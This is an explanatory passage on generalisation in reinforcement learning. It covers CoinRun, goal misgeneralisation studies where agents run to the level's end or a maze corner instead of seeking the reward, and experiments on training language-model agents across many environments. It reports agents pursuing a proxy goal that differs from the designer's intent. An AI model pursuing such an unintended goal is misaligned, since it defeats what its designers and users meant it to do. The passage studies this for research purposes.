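In a computer game, a researcher can control what varies. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only reward. A program generates each level from a number called a seed, so researchers can make as many levels as they want and keep some for testing.

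Each level is a small environment with its own layout. An agent trained on only a few levels can memorise the moves that work in each, but an agent trained on many has to learn skills that apply to all of them, such as when to jump. The paper reports that, given enough training levels and time, its algorithms learned to play all CoinRun levels nearly optimally.

However, the test levels came from the same generator as the training levels, and the coin was at the far right in all of them. Good results on new levels therefore show that the agent can handle new layouts, but not whether it is looking for the coin or just running to the right.

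### Two goals that earn the same reward

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that agents trained with a coin at the right-hand end of the level often ran past it to the end when it was placed somewhere else. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills under new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Similarly, agents trained in mazes with cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

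An agent that runs to the right can still collect a misplaced coin on the way, so its score should be compared with a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end. The agent got the coin in 59.1% of test levels where the coin had been moved, compared with 55.5% for a program that moved or jumped to the right at random. The agent didn't seek out the coin, so its small advantage may have come just from avoiding obstacles.

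Training on more levels of the same kind would not have corrected this. Reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end earn the same reward in every training level, so their average reward is the same however many levels are added. An invariance penalty would not help either, for the same reason that it could not separate digits from colours in Ye and colleagues' example.

Moving the coin in even a few levels makes a difference. Suppose the coin is worth 10 points and a share q of the training levels has it in a random place. If an agent that runs to the end misses 41% of those coins, as the one above did, its average loss compared with an agent that always finds the coin is

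10 · 0.41 · q

At q = 0, the loss is zero however many levels there are. At q = 0.02, the loss is only 0.08 points per level, but the agent would miss about 820 coins over 100,000 levels. Those failures are the only evidence in the training data that distinguishes the two goals. Whether an agent learns from such rare failures depends on the training algorithm.

In the 2021 experiments, goal misgeneralisation became less frequent as the researchers placed the coin at random in a larger share of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in a level even when the coin's position varied only within the rightmost 20% during training. Apparently, that range was enough to make running to the end a poor strategy, and the agent's own bias led it to seek coins in the rest of the level too.

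*CoinRun* also describes an agent that learned to seek the coin with the help of further, unrewarded experience in levels where the coin had been moved. An agent can learn from such experience that the coin and the end of the level are separate, but not which of them the designer wanted it to seek, so the training method has to supply that preference in some other way.

### Language models trained on many tasks

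For a language model, an environment can be a type of puzzle, a simulated household or a shopping website. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) trained language-model agents by reinforcement learning in one environment at a time and tested them in the others. Success rates rose significantly in the training environment but often fell in the others. The size of the fall depended on the training environment, and two properties related to planning best explained the differences. This explanation is tentative because the study compared so few environments.

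To test whether variety helps, researchers need to vary the number of environments while keeping the amount of training fixed, and test on kinds of task that were not in the training set. *RLVE* (2025) comes close to this design. It trained each of four language models on collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments with automatically checkable answers, using the same set-up each time, and tested them on 50 other environments. All four models did better on the held-out environments when trained on larger collections. A single environment could already generate unlimited problems, so the benefit did not come from having more examples. But a larger collection is also more likely to include something similar to a test environment, which would help in the same way as the renditions in CLIP's training data.

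*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared training on 20,000 problems from one type of code-reasoning task with training on the same number spread over four types, and tested the models on mathematics and programming. The models trained on four types did better in mathematics. One of the three added types might have caused the improvement, rather than the variety itself, because the comparison did not include training on each of them alone.

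These tasks mostly test reasoning. The results are less encouraging for agents that act on what they see. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) trained agents that work with both images and text. Its main experiments used a fixed total budget, so each environment got fewer examples as the number of environments grew. The paper therefore repeated the comparison with 256 examples per environment. The OOD success rate was highest with 60 environments, at 36.4%, and fell to 23.6% with 160, despite much more training data in total.

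Success under the training conditions also fell, from a peak of 66.3% with 40 environments to 42.1% with 160. The agents therefore had trouble learning the larger set of tasks, so the decline does not show that variety itself harms generalisation. A method that chose the mix of environments did better than training on all of them.

Controlled evidence about language-model agents is still scarce. Several experiments cover only a few environments. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), for example, uses five, including online shopping, question answering with a search engine and household tasks, which leaves few kinds of task to hold out. A task held out of reinforcement learning may also have appeared in the model's pretraining text. A clean test would have to control the data in both stages of training. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did this for CLIP, which has only one stage.
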